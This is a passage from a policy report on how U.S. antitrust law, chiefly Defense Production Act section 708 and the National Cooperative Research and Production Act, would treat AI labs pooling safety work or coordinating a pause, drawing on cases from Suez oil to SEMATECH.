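| Their staff compare launch dates over dinner after a meeting. | No, unless an approved plan covered the exchange and they followed the rules on meetings. |
| They continue the tests after the Attorney General has ended the agreement. | No, but they keep the defence for what they did before it ended. |

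Congress created doubt about whether the defence covers a delay when it changed subsection (j) in 1991. Until then, the subsection covered any "act or omission to act". It now covers "any action taken", and a lab that pauses is mostly refraining from action. A court would probably still allow the defence, because agreeing to a pause is itself an action. Another part of section 708 also implies that omissions are protected, because it withdraws protection for "any act or omission" after an agreement ends. An agreement on medical supplies that FEMA drafted in 2020 expressly included omissions.

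### State law and contracts

The defence applies to the federal antitrust laws, the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and "any similar law of any State". It is wider than the protection under the wartime certificates, which did not mention state law. If a state attorney general sued the participants under state antitrust law, they could raise the same defence as they could against the Justice Department.

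The Congressional Research Service thinks the defence probably does not extend to state consumer protection laws, which generally forbid fraud, deception and unfair business practices. Section 708 includes the FTC's statute only so far as it concerns unfair methods of competition, so it leaves out the statute's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which is federal consumer protection law.

Some commentators disagree, arguing that plaintiffs use consumer protection claims as substitutes for antitrust claims, so the state laws behind them should count as "similar". Companies still face a risk from these claims. A federal court allowed claims under both state antitrust and consumer protection laws to go ahead against generic drug manufacturers accused of fixing prices. Congress could remove the uncertainty by extending the defence to consumer protection claims.

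Section 708 also gives a company a defence against a breach-of-contract claim if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did, during an emergency, to carry out an approved agreement. The company must still do what it can to limit the other side's losses. A lab that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date might need this defence during a coordinated pause, but it would have to show that there was an emergency. Pooled safety work would seldom require a lab to break its contracts.

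### How Congress tightened the 1950 provision

The original section 708 was far more generous. It exempted anything companies did or refrained from doing at the president's request under an approved agreement. Congress adjusted the exemption several times over the next two decades. A 1955 amendment ended the exemption for conduct after the Attorney General withdrew approval of an agreement. For a time, the exemption applied only to agreements on military equipment that the Defense Department bought, but Congress removed that limit in 1969.

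The December 1975 rewrite replaced the exemption with a defence and added most of the present procedure, including the finding of a threat, the agency rules, the transcripts, the Attorney General's finding about less anticompetitive alternatives, and automatic expiry. A Senate report on the changes accepted that companies would still need some protection but called for language that "limits and narrows" it.

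Congress rewrote the defence again in 1991. The new text was stricter in that it expressly placed the burden of proof on the company and required active government supervision, but it dropped an earlier requirement that the company have acted in good faith. A plaintiff who suspects bad faith must now prove that the company intended to violate the antitrust laws.

### The act's expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among four sections that have no expiry date.

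The rest of the act has recently survived on short extensions. It lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The House passed a stopgap funding bill on September 1 that moved the date to December 11, 2026, and the president signed it the next day, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. That was still the deadline as of December 5.

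A bill in the House, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring parts to September 30, 2031. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in mid-August the Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

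If the deadline passed without a renewal, section 708 and its antitrust defence would remain in force. But new agreements could become harder to justify, because the section that defines "national defense" is not one of the four exempt from the deadline. Companies under an AI agreement could then face a dispute over whether the term still had its broad meaning, and they would have to prove that the antitrust defence applied.

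## What have Defense Production Act agreements been used for, and did they work?

The government has used voluntary agreements to increase the supply of something the country needed or to share out a limited supply. In the 1950s, oil companies used them to supply Europe during two interruptions in Middle Eastern oil, and Europe got through both. FEMA's agreement on medical supplies for COVID-19 came too late to make much difference. Two newer efforts, on nuclear fuel and munitions, are too recent to judge.

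Agreements were common at first. The government approved 30 within a year of the act's passage, during the Korean War, when firms still had full antitrust immunity. Members included manufacturers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks, according to *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020). Agencies have since used them much less. FEMA was the only one to start a new agreement between 2018 and 2024, according to *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Five of the seven departments GAO reviewed did not use the power because they had other ways of coordinating with industry or were still working out what such agreements were good for.

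### Oil for Europe

In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, which a British company had run, and Europe stood to lose much of its fuel. By May 31, the newspaper Dawn reported, American oil companies had agreed to a voluntary plan sponsored by the Petroleum Administration, a federal agency. If Iranian supplies fell sharply, those that produced oil abroad would send more of it to Britain and other European countries. Nineteen companies eventually took part.

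Iran's exports did stop that summer and stayed very low until 1954, but companies pumped more oil elsewhere and Europe avoided a serious shortage. It is hard to measure how much the agreement helped, because American companies stood to profit from replacing a British rival's oil anyway.

The second crisis was more sudden. In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and the Suez Canal and some Middle Eastern pipelines closed. Time's *Waves from Suez* (1956) reported that France had only enough oil for about two months at the start of December.

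A shortage of tankers limited oil deliveries. With the Suez Canal shut, a ship carrying oil from the Persian Gulf to Europe had to sail round Africa, so the same fleet delivered less oil each month. Companies could save time by sending Europe oil from the Americas and by exchanging cargoes so that each ship took a shorter route. To plan this, rivals had to tell one another what oil they had, where their ships were and which customers were waiting, which most antitrust lawyers would normally tell them not to do.

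Fifteen companies planned the work through a Middle East Emergency Committee, under an existing agreement on foreign oil supplies. Attorney General Herbert Brownell approved the arrangement reluctantly. He said it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", but the non-communist world had too few tankers to manage otherwise, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss*. On November 30 the director of defense mobilization asked the Interior Secretary to authorise the companies to coordinate what they had been doing separately. A British minister told Parliament that this would make better use of tankers, according to Hansard's *Oil Supplies*. Britain rationed petrol until the following May, but Europe got through the winter.

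Some members of Congress thought the agreements protected a cartel. In 1953 the Justice Department sued five of the largest American oil companies, alleging that they belonged to an international cartel. Three years later the government let some of the same companies plan Europe's oil supply together. American oil prices rose in January 1957, during the operation. Two Senate subcommittees held hearings that year. *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (U.S. Senate, 1957) collects documents on the emergency committee, oil prices and the lawsuit.

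In 1958 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted 29 oil companies on charges of using the Suez crisis to fix crude oil and gasoline prices. It was the first large criminal price-fixing case against the industry in more than 20 years, according to Time's *Suez Aftermath*. The companies' immunity didn't prevent the indictment because it covered only conduct under the approved agreement. A federal judge acquitted them in 1960.

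The acquittal weakens the charge that the companies used the emergency as cover for price fixing. It does not refute the broader complaint that the biggest companies learned a great deal about one another's business through joint planning. AI labs that met to plan safety tests would face the same suspicion if they all raised their prices a few months later.

### Ships for a future war

The Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, sponsors two standing agreements with shipping companies that are meant to give the military access to ships if the country mobilizes for a major war. One covers tankers, and the other covers cargo ships and the equipment that moves containers between ship, road and rail. The agreements date from the 1980s and 1990s, and the government has renewed them every five years.

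Members can plan with their competitors and the armed forces how they would supply those ships. Cargo carriers that join also get priority for the military's peacetime freight. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements are useful because the industry and the military meet regularly to plan. That is the sponsor's own opinion, and the plans have not yet been tested in a mass mobilization.

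### Medical supplies for COVID-19

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. Two weeks later he authorised the health and homeland security secretaries to set up voluntary agreements. FEMA, part of the homeland security department, began work on one in April, established it on August 17 and held the first meeting to carry it out in October. The first plan of action, on masks, gloves and other protective equipment, followed on December 8, nearly nine months after the emergency began.

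Private organizations "with significant national capability and capacity" could join the agreement if FEMA invited them, according to a FEMA fact sheet. The plan on protective equipment let federal agencies collect data from companies to estimate how much the country needed, and let companies and officials coordinate distribution. Distributors normally have to decide alone which hospitals to supply. If two distributors agreed that one would serve the Northeast and the other the South, a court would probably treat the agreement as an illegal division of the market. Under the plan, they could discuss where scarce masks should go, with officials present.

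By October 2021, five plans were active, covering protective equipment, drugs, test kits, medical devices and medical gases. FEMA's administrator or a delegate chaired the meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC attended (Federal Register, 2021). The following February, FEMA (2022) published another plan, on transporting medical supplies.

The groups under these plans did little. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the protective equipment group met until spring 2021 and sent its findings and recommendations to other agencies. The groups on devices, test kits and drugs met between June and August 2021 and found no need to continue. The medical gases group focused on oxygen and planned to meet through the autumn.

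Officials told GAO at that point that the agreement had created channels to industry that did not exist when the pandemic started, including a list of contacts they could use until 2025. They also said they now knew how to set up such an agreement and could do it faster next time. FEMA officials and industry representatives were more critical in GAO's 2025 review. They said the agreement was well intended but came "too late to have a meaningful impact" and duplicated other efforts.

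Most of what the act achieved in the pandemic came from federal money and from powers other than its agreements. Agencies used Title I priority orders to speed the delivery of more than 800 million N95 masks. American production of those masks rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million, which GAO credits to federal investment and the manufacturers' own spending. Officials also coordinated companies informally. When mask and ventilator makers were competing for the same scarce fabric, the health department helped them find other suppliers and other ways to make it. Companies could also get antitrust advice on COVID-19 projects faster outside the act, since the Justice Department and the FTC had promised to answer such requests within seven days.

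A list of contacts is a small result for a year's work. It might be more useful to AI labs, which could need to warn one another of a dangerous flaw within hours.

### Nuclear fuel

American reactors depend heavily on foreign enriched uranium. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies to secure a domestic supply. The Energy Department announced a consortium that August, held the consortium's first meeting on October 23, and published a draft agreement on November 17, giving the public a week to comment.

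The Justice Department approved the agreement on December 12 and published its approval a week later in its *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025). The Energy Department soon revised the agreement. The Justice Department approved the new version and its plans of action on April 17, 2026, and published both approvals on April 23.

The revised agreement has three committees, each with its own plan of action. One covers mining, conversion and enrichment, another covers making fuel, recycling it and using it in reactors, and the third covers workers, supply chains and finance. According to *DOE releases draft agreement for nuclear fuel cycle consortium* (Rorie, 2025), the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy was to lead the consortium under the draft. The Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce federal antitrust law, were to help run the consortium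 by sitting on its steering committee alongside industry members.

Companies at every stage of the business can now discuss how much fuel reactors will need and what is holding up supply. This could greatly affect investment, because a company is unlikely to build an enrichment plant unless it expects customers, and utilities are unlikely to order from a plant that may never open. Enrichers and utilities could already sign contracts with each other, but competing enrichers could not compare their plans for new plants without antitrust risk.

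It is less clear whether members may share prices. Companies asked whether one purpose of the consortium was to share prices and develop the market. The Department of Energy's *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025) says that members may share some information where the president's order makes it necessary, and that each committee must define its activities with help from the Justice Department and the FTC. It advises companies to get their own lawyers. This is a cautious answer for firms that risk treble damages, and an AI agreement would need to say more definitely what members may share about launch dates and computing capacity.

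Membership is free, but members pay their own costs. Only companies that produce or use nuclear fuel can take part, although a committee may invite outside experts as observers. A similar rule for AI would limit universities and independent testing groups to observing pooled safety work, even when they knew more about the tests than the labs did.

More than 90 companies had joined by April 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced a campaign called "Nuclear Dominance — 3 by 33". It aims to secure a competitive domestic fuel supply and speed up advanced reactors by 2033, and to explore how the agreement could help with workers, finance and innovation. The work was to begin with a series of 60-day sprints, but The Northern Miner's *US plans ‘sprints’ in uranium output, reactor builds* noted that the department did not disclose their content. No results from the sprints appear to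 be public as of early December 2026. New fuel plants take years to build, so signed orders or construction plans would be a fairer early test than increased fuel production.

### Munitions

The presidential memorandum of June 11, 2026 declared that limits on munitions production capacity and supply chains called for voluntary agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had pushed for this for nine months. He said it would allow suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*.

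Cadenazzi's example was the solid rocket motor, which propels many missiles. He wanted to bring all the manufacturers into one room to discuss investment and production. They could also talk about shortages of materials and electronics, hiring and engineering problems, and how to get new products certified faster. In his view, companies could not have these conversations unless the government provided a framework.

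That overstates the legal problem. Rivals may discuss technical standards or training without a special statute, as long as they do not use the meetings to restrain competition. Comparing how many motors each planned to build would be much riskier, and an approved agreement would help most with those discussions. The memorandum supplied only the finding of a threat, so in June the Pentagon and its suppliers still had to draft the agreements and get them approved. Cadenazzi was describing his hopes for the talks, so his remarks are not evidence of whether the talks produced more missiles.

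### More supply, never less

In all these cases the government wanted more of a product or a better way to distribute it. Nobody appears to have used a voluntary agreement to make an industry produce less overall.

Distributing goods to one customer means withholding them from others. A tanker that took oil to France in 1956 could not take it anywhere else, and a mask that went to one hospital did not go to another, but someone still received the oil and the mask. If AI labs agreed to a coordinated pause, no customer would get the postponed model until the pause ended.

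Munitions come closest to an exception. Cadenazzi said that 10 to 12 companies wanted to make solid rocket motors, and he asked how the Pentagon should approach that market. If he and the companies decided that there was room for only six, the others would have to stay out, even though the approved aim would still be to produce more motors. Officials who approved such a plan would be accepting the kind of restraint on competition that worries courts most, and AI labs could cite their approval as a partial precedent.

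The DPA's history could count against AI labs, even though the statute no longer requires an agreement to expand supply. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that presidents have traditionally used the DPA to secure tangible goods in a crisis. Mehra mainly criticizes President Biden's 2023 order that AI developers report on their models and safety tests, because it collected information instead of increasing production and because many of the dangers it named were speculative. A judge who agreed might be skeptical of using the DPA for either a coordinated pause or an agreement to share safety tests.

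The voluntary agreements only partly fit Mehra's account. All of them concern tangible goods, but several were not responses to an immediate crisis. The shipping agreements are preparation for a war that may never happen, and the nuclear consortium has goals for 2033. FEMA's agreement consisted largely of collecting information. Mehra also accepts that manufacturers may use voluntary agreements to plan for future crises. Labs could therefore present pooled safety work as preparation for an AI emergency and cite the shipping agreements as a model.

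A coordinated pause has no such model. The DPA does let the government limit how companies use scarce resources, but by compulsion. Under Title I, an official can issue an allocation order that caps how much of a material goes to a particular purpose. The government issued only one such order between 2018 and 2024, for medical supplies in April 2020, and the health department used it to make two companies sell the department their imported masks. Here too, the aim was to move goods to where officials thought people needed them more.

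### Months to get started

Setting up an agreement from scratch has recently taken most of a year. The Suez companies moved much faster because they already had one.

| Case | What prompted it | Agreement | Plan of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez oil | The canal closed in early November 1956 | Already existed | Officials moved to activate it on November 30, after about a month |
| COVID-19 supplies | Presidential order of March 27, 2020 | August 17, 2020, after nearly five months | December 8, 2020, after more than eight months |
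| Nuclear fuel | Presidential order of May 23, 2025 | Approval published December 19, 2025, after nearly seven months | Approval of the current plans published April 23, 2026, after eleven months |

These figures don't include the time it takes to persuade a president to act. Cadenazzi needed nine months to get the memorandum for munitions, and drafting could begin only after that.

FEMA officials blamed their delay partly on the act's waiting periods, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. The waiting periods probably explain only a small part of the delay, because FEMA already had its own rules for voluntary agreements and the other waits are short.

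A shortage of trained people may have mattered more. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees when the pandemic began. It received 26 more from FEMA and other agencies, but many of them first had to learn how the act worked, according to a FEMA self-assessment that GAO summarizes. An agency that sponsored an AI agreement would need people who understand both section 708 and frontier models, and there are probably few of them.

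Pooled safety work could go ahead despite an eleven-month delay, because labs can already do much of it under the rule of reason. An agreement would mainly reduce their legal risk. A coordinated pause is more urgent. If labs wanted to pause because a test had revealed a dangerous ability, an agreement eleven months later would be of little use.

The Suez case suggests that labs should seek the agreement before they need it, with a plan of action ready for officials to activate. Whether and when officials activated it would then depend on the sponsoring government's priorities. In 1956 Washington held back the oil companies' plan while it pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt, although Europe was already short of oil. The State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly*, a chapter of its published diplomatic records, places the activation of the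 plan and the decision to withdraw within the same four weeks. A government anxious to stay ahead of China might be just as slow to activate a pause.

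## What does the National Cooperative Research Act change for joint research?

Competing firms can start joint research without a government invitation. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the firms also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they owe single rather than treble damages when they lose an antitrust suit. They can still be sued, and neither protection covers most agreements to hold back a firm's own research or products. The act therefore offers much more to AI companies that pool safety work than to those that coordinate a pause.

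### Fear of Japan

In the early 1980s, many members of Congress believed that American companies were losing ground to Japanese rivals that did research together. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. Japan's trade ministry could approve joint research and exempt the participants from the country's antitrust law. *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (Wright 1986) describes how concern about Japanese competition led to the American law.

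The Reagan administration argued that fear of treble damages was discouraging useful joint research. An assistant commerce secretary testified that no major company's lawyers would let its chief executive take the risk. The evidence for this was thin. Justice Department officials told Congress that legal uncertainty was preventing ventures but could not name one. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, told senators that businesses avoided joint ventures because the ventures were hard to manage, not because of antitrust law.

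Few legislators shared these doubts. The House passed its bill by 417 votes to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0, and President Reagan signed the final version on October 11, 1984.

### The threat to MCC

Supporters of the law had one prominent example, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. More than twenty companies owned it, including Control Data, Kodak, Boeing and National Semiconductor. It did long-term research for them on computer architecture, chip packaging, software and computer-aided chip design. Control Data expected its $14 million investment to give it access within three years to research costing about $119 million.

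In January 1983 Joseph Alioto, a well-known plaintiffs' lawyer, wrote to the chairmen of MCC's member companies threatening an antitrust suit. MCC's founders said many companies hesitated to join because they feared liability. The founders and MCC's president, Admiral Bobby Inman, then lobbied for the act at almost every congressional hearing on the subject.

MCC's members went ahead despite a real legal threat, investing a total of $600 million and employing 260 scientists. All but two were Fortune 500 companies, so they could afford good lawyers and a long case. A group of small firms might have given up. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* (2012) reports that MCC has since dissolved.

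### What the act guarantees

Under the current text, U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), no court may treat a qualifying venture as illegal per se. The judge must consider everything that affects competition, including competition in research and in finished products, and must count worldwide capacity where appropriate. A venture that included every American maker of a product might therefore survive if strong foreign makers remained outside it. The same test applies in suits under state antitrust law.

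A defendant who wins an ordinary antitrust case usually still pays its own legal fees. Under the NCRPA, a joint venture that wins can recover them if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". This gives lawyers some reason not to bring weak cases.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter of guidance for its antitrust staff, confirms that firms get both of these protections automatically. Only the limit on damages depends on notification. That limit covers private suits, suits by state attorneys general and damages under state law. It does not stop the federal government from asking a court to end a venture, and it does not protect conduct that violates an earlier antitrust order against the venture.

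### How to notify

Any member can notify on behalf of the whole venture, and must do so within 90 days after the members sign their written agreement. The procedure is short:

1. The member sends a notification to the Justice Department and the FTC at the same time. It names all the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives.
2. The Justice Department drafts a public notice for the Federal Register and shows it to the venture, which has two working days to object. If they cannot agree on the wording, the venture can withdraw.
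3. The department publishes the notice within 30 days of receiving the notification. Protection starts on publication, or after the 30 days if the department is late.
4. When a member joins or leaves, the venture has 90 days to report the change.

The public notice gives only the members' names and a general description of the work. The rest of the notification stays confidential, so firms do not have to reveal exactly what they are researching. Updates can be very brief. A December 2021 notice in the Federal Register reported only that the drug company Biogen had joined the R Consortium, a group that supports the R programming language.

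Publishing a venture's notice does not mean that the government approves of the venture. Agency staff check each notification for antitrust problems and may open an inquiry, but they publish the notice either way. Neither side in a later lawsuit can use the agencies' handling of the notification to argue that the venture was lawful or unlawful.

A venture still needs to describe its research carefully in its notification, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the notification's scope. If a venture filed a notification covering battery research and then began work on electric motors, a plaintiff harmed by the motor project could claim treble damages until the venture updated its notification. A plaintiff who sued before the notification took effect could also claim treble damages.

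### What a venture saves

Suppose a research venture unlawfully shuts out a competitor, and the competitor proves a loss of $100 million and spends $10 million on lawyers. A venture that notified the government must add interest on the loss from the date the harm began, unless the court finds that unjust. Three years of simple interest at 4 percent would add $12 million.

| | Without notification | With notification |
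|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra damages from trebling | $200 million | None |
| Interest before judgment | None assumed | $12 million |
| Plaintiff's legal costs | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$310 million** | **$122 million** |

Notification saves the venture $188 million. It also gives the plaintiff less reason to sue, since the award is much smaller but the work and the chance of losing are the same.

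### What counts as a joint venture

The act uses "joint venture" broadly. The firms do not have to set up a company or build a laboratory. Any group of activities by two or more parties can qualify, including an attempt to make a contract, if its purpose is one or more of the following:

- theoretical analysis, experiments or the systematic study of observable facts
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
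- turning scientific findings into experimental applications, such as prototypes
- producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with that production
- collecting, exchanging and analysing information about research or production

The venture may keep its results secret, patent them and license them. It does not have to admit every competitor or share what it learns with the public.

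### What the definition leaves out

Eight exclusions in 15 U.S.C. § 4301(b) narrow this definition considerably. The examples below involve two hypothetical competing battery makers that jointly research and manufacture a new type of battery.

| Clause | Excluded conduct | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | They tell each other what they charge carmakers. | The venture reasonably requires the information. |
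| 2 | Agreements involving how members market, distribute or provide any product or service | They agree on a launch date for batteries that each sells. | Members may divide the venture's output among themselves and license its inventions. |
| 3 | Restricting or requiring the sale, licensing or sharing of things developed outside the venture, or members' other research | They promise to stop their separate battery research. | The restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results. |
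| 4 | Dividing a market with a competitor | One takes carmakers as customers and the other takes phone makers. | None |
| 5 | Exchanging information on production outside the venture | They compare next year's output plans for their older batteries. | The venture reasonably requires the information. |
| 6 | Agreements involving production outside the venture | They agree to make fewer older batteries. | None |
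| 7 | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | They make an ordinary battery together in an old factory. | The facilities make a new product or use a new technology. |
| 8 | Restricting or requiring members' other activities, where clauses 2, 3 and 6 do not already apply | They forbid each other to join an unrelated trade group. | The venture reasonably requires the restriction. |

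The NCRPA does not cover conduct on this list, so a court judges it under ordinary antitrust law, including the per se rule and treble damages where they apply. The conduct may still be legal, and the rest of the venture can keep its protection. If the battery makers fixed prices during a meeting at their laboratory, they could not defend the price fixing as part of the research.

Firms can share cost data if their joint project needs it, but they cannot justify an agreement on launch dates that way, because clause 2 has no general exception for a venture's needs. Clause 3 lets members limit one another's outside research only to protect secrets and results. A promise to stop research because it is dangerous would not qualify, so a coordinated pause would usually fall outside the act. Pooled safety work would mainly need to avoid the exchanges in clauses 1 and 5.

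### Production and standards

The 1984 act covered only research and development, so firms that invented something together lost the act's protection if they went on to manufacture it together. *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992) records that some academics and business leaders thought this was too narrow by the early 1990s. The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) extended the act to joint production and the testing connected with it.

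Congress wanted joint production to take place in the United States, so the Act limits a production venture's liability to single damages only if its main production facilities are there. Everyone who controls a member must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American firms no worse than its own. This second condition excludes few firms, because the Justice Department counts a country's treaty obligations as part of its law and says that most countries qualify. Courts still judge a venture that fails either condition under the rule of reason.

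In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards development organizations, which write voluntary technical standards, such as methods for testing a material's strength. To qualify, an organization must be open, balance the interests involved, offer appeals and work by consensus. To get the limit on damages, it must file a notice within 90 days of starting work on a standard. ASTM International, one of the largest of these organizations, filed its notice on September 15, 2004, 85 days after the extension became law, according to a later Federal Register notice.

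The Act gives companies that help write a standard much less protection than it gives the standards organization. Its definition of a standards organization excludes them, so the organization may owe single damages while a company whose engineer helped write the standard owes treble damages for the same violation. AI labs that want protection for themselves would do better to form a joint research venture than to rely on a standards body.

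### Would courts have decided the same way?

Several law professors told Congress that the act was unnecessary because antitrust law already tolerated joint research. Wright's review of the cases largely supports that view. No court had held joint research and development itself illegal, and the Justice Department had said in 1980 that the rule of reason applied to joint research with a legitimate business purpose. Even the act's sponsors said it clarified the law rather than revised it.

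The case closest to a counterexample was *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979). Sylvania and General Electric had each brought Kodak a new camera flash. Kodak agreed to develop the flashes jointly on condition that the two companies told no other camera maker, so its competitors could not prepare cameras that worked with them. A jury found this an unreasonable restraint of trade. The appeals court agreed that the evidence could support that finding, and noted that General Electric had kept a desirable invention off the market for two years to suit Kodak.

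The court reached this result under the rule of reason, so the NCRPA would not have given Kodak a more lenient test. *Berkey* also doesn't support a coordinated pause, because the judges treated the delay of a useful product as a loss to consumers.

The critics were probably right about the legal test but understated the effect of single damages, which were new and greatly reduced what a losing defendant would owe. The act also removed a small risk that a judge would treat joint research as illegal per se. The Supreme Court had condemned some joint ventures on that basis and had never overruled those decisions, although the ventures were vehicles for fixing prices or dividing markets.

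Firms have certainly used it. They notified 1,343 ventures between 1985 and August 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. That total does not tell us how many ventures the act created, because firms also had reason to notify projects that they would have started anyway. Companies were already cooperating informally on research before 1984, as Sovinsky (2022) notes in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*

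### Do research ventures help firms collude?

Managers who meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. All four had taken part in research ventures, though this does not prove that they used the ventures to fix prices. Economists have looked for broader evidence.

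*Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* is an early version of Sovinsky's study, written with Eric Helland when she published as Goeree. It uses a 1993 change in how the Justice Department treats cartels. From then on, the first company to report a cartel automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation had begun. Price fixing became riskier, because any member could turn in the others, but joint research was as useful as before. If companies then joined fewer research ventures, some of them had presumably valued the ventures partly as a way to collude.

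Using data on ventures and companies from 1986 to 2001, Sovinsky estimated that the probability of joining a venture fell by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. These are averages over different definitions of each market, and the individual estimates vary widely, from 21 to 90 percent for computer and semiconductor makers.

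Other changes in the same period could also explain this finding. The internet boom began in the mid-1990s, AT&T's break-up was still reshaping telecommunications, and American high-technology firms were recovering in world markets. Federal grants for joint research also fell sharply. Sovinsky acknowledges that she could not fully control for changes within each industry. But she found that the new policy had no significant effect on companies' research spending or patents, which makes a general loss of interest in research a less likely explanation.

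Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used a different test, based on market shares. Companies that use joint research to cut their costs should sell more and gain customers from companies outside the venture, while those that use it to collude should sell less at higher prices and lose customers to them. The economists started from the 785 ventures that firms had notified between 1985 and 1999 and compared the members with other companies in the same industries.

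Companies whose research partners were not competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, which suggests that the research made them more efficient. Companies whose partners included competitors had no significant change on average, but those whose ventures connected them with a large part of their industry lost 2.8 points, as the economists would expect if the companies were colluding. Poor management of large groups is not an obvious explanation for the loss, because large groups of non-competitors gained market share.

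Duso and colleagues counted all the competitors that a company joined in any of its ventures. In 1999 Chevron shared ventures with nine of its 31 competitors, though never with more than five in a single venture. An official who looked at one notification at a time could easily miss such a network. Duso and colleagues estimate that the danger of collusion begins when a company's ventures connect it with about 18 percent of its direct competitors.

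The NCRPA sets no limit on a venture's size. The European Community was more cautious. Its 1985 exemption for joint research excluded competing manufacturers if together they made more than 20 percent of the products that the research might improve or replace. Such a limit would be awkward for frontier labs because there are so few of them. If there were five, a lab that worked with one other would be connected with 25 percent of its competitors. The 18 percent estimate may not apply to such a small industry, though, since half the industries in the study had 34 or more firms.

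## What did SEMATECH achieve, and at what cost to competition?

Because the NCRPA sets no limit on size, a joint venture can include most of an industry. In 1987 fourteen companies with about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". It helped American firms catch up with Japan in manufacturing equipment and probably let its members spend less on research. The evidence that it revived the industry is much weaker. Smaller firms complained that they gained little from it, and three members left within six years.

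### Half the money came from the Pentagon

The world market share of American companies that made chips for sale fell from 57 percent in 1981 to 43 percent in 1986, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the first annual report of a federal advisory council on the consortium. By 1986 only two of these companies still made dynamic memory chips, which computers use for their main memory. Japanese firms gained the most from this decline. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips.

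That December Congress authorised the Defense Department to pay up to half of SEMATECH's costs. The department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Only American-owned companies could join, and members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments.

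The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) oversaw the grant. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) records that DARPA withheld its agreement until SEMATECH promised to provide a more detailed plan and to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside projects. From then on DARPA approved the annual plans and had a non-voting seat on the board, but the companies chose the research. A SEMATECH executive told GAO that DARPA had not pushed the consortium toward military work.

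Officials played a lighter role in SEMATECH than they do in a DPA voluntary agreement, where they must call or approve any meeting at which members make decisions. SEMATECH relied more on its own rules. Its charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws barred it from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced theirs. These rules kept it from much of the conduct that the NCRPA does not protect.

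Federal money also helped hold the group together. Robert Noyce, the Intel co-founder who ran SEMATECH, said the government's decision to take part was a major reason members' commitment grew during 1988, because it convinced them that the consortium would last.

### Rivals in one laboratory

SEMATECH set up its laboratory and a small chip factory in Austin, Texas. Of its 400 technical staff, about 220 were on loan from member companies for six to 30 months. They did the research and then took what they learned back to their employers.

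SEMATECH asked its members to lend it people in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field, and one member screened seven applicants for each one it sent to Austin for an interview. Because companies might hesitate to lend their best engineers to a laboratory shared with competitors, SEMATECH promised not to hire them permanently unless their employer agreed.

The members meant to share what SEMATECH called generic technology, which was knowledge of how to make chips rather than designs for particular chips. They planned to make circuits with lines 0.8 microns wide, then 0.5, then 0.35 by 1993. (A micron is a millionth of a metre, and narrower lines fit more circuitry on a chip.)

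SEMATECH could easily share how it built its factory. Contractors finished the building in 32 weeks, while a similar plant typically took two years. In November 1988, more than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department attended a three-day workshop on its construction. Six of the 14 members planned to use the same technology to build or upgrade their own factories.

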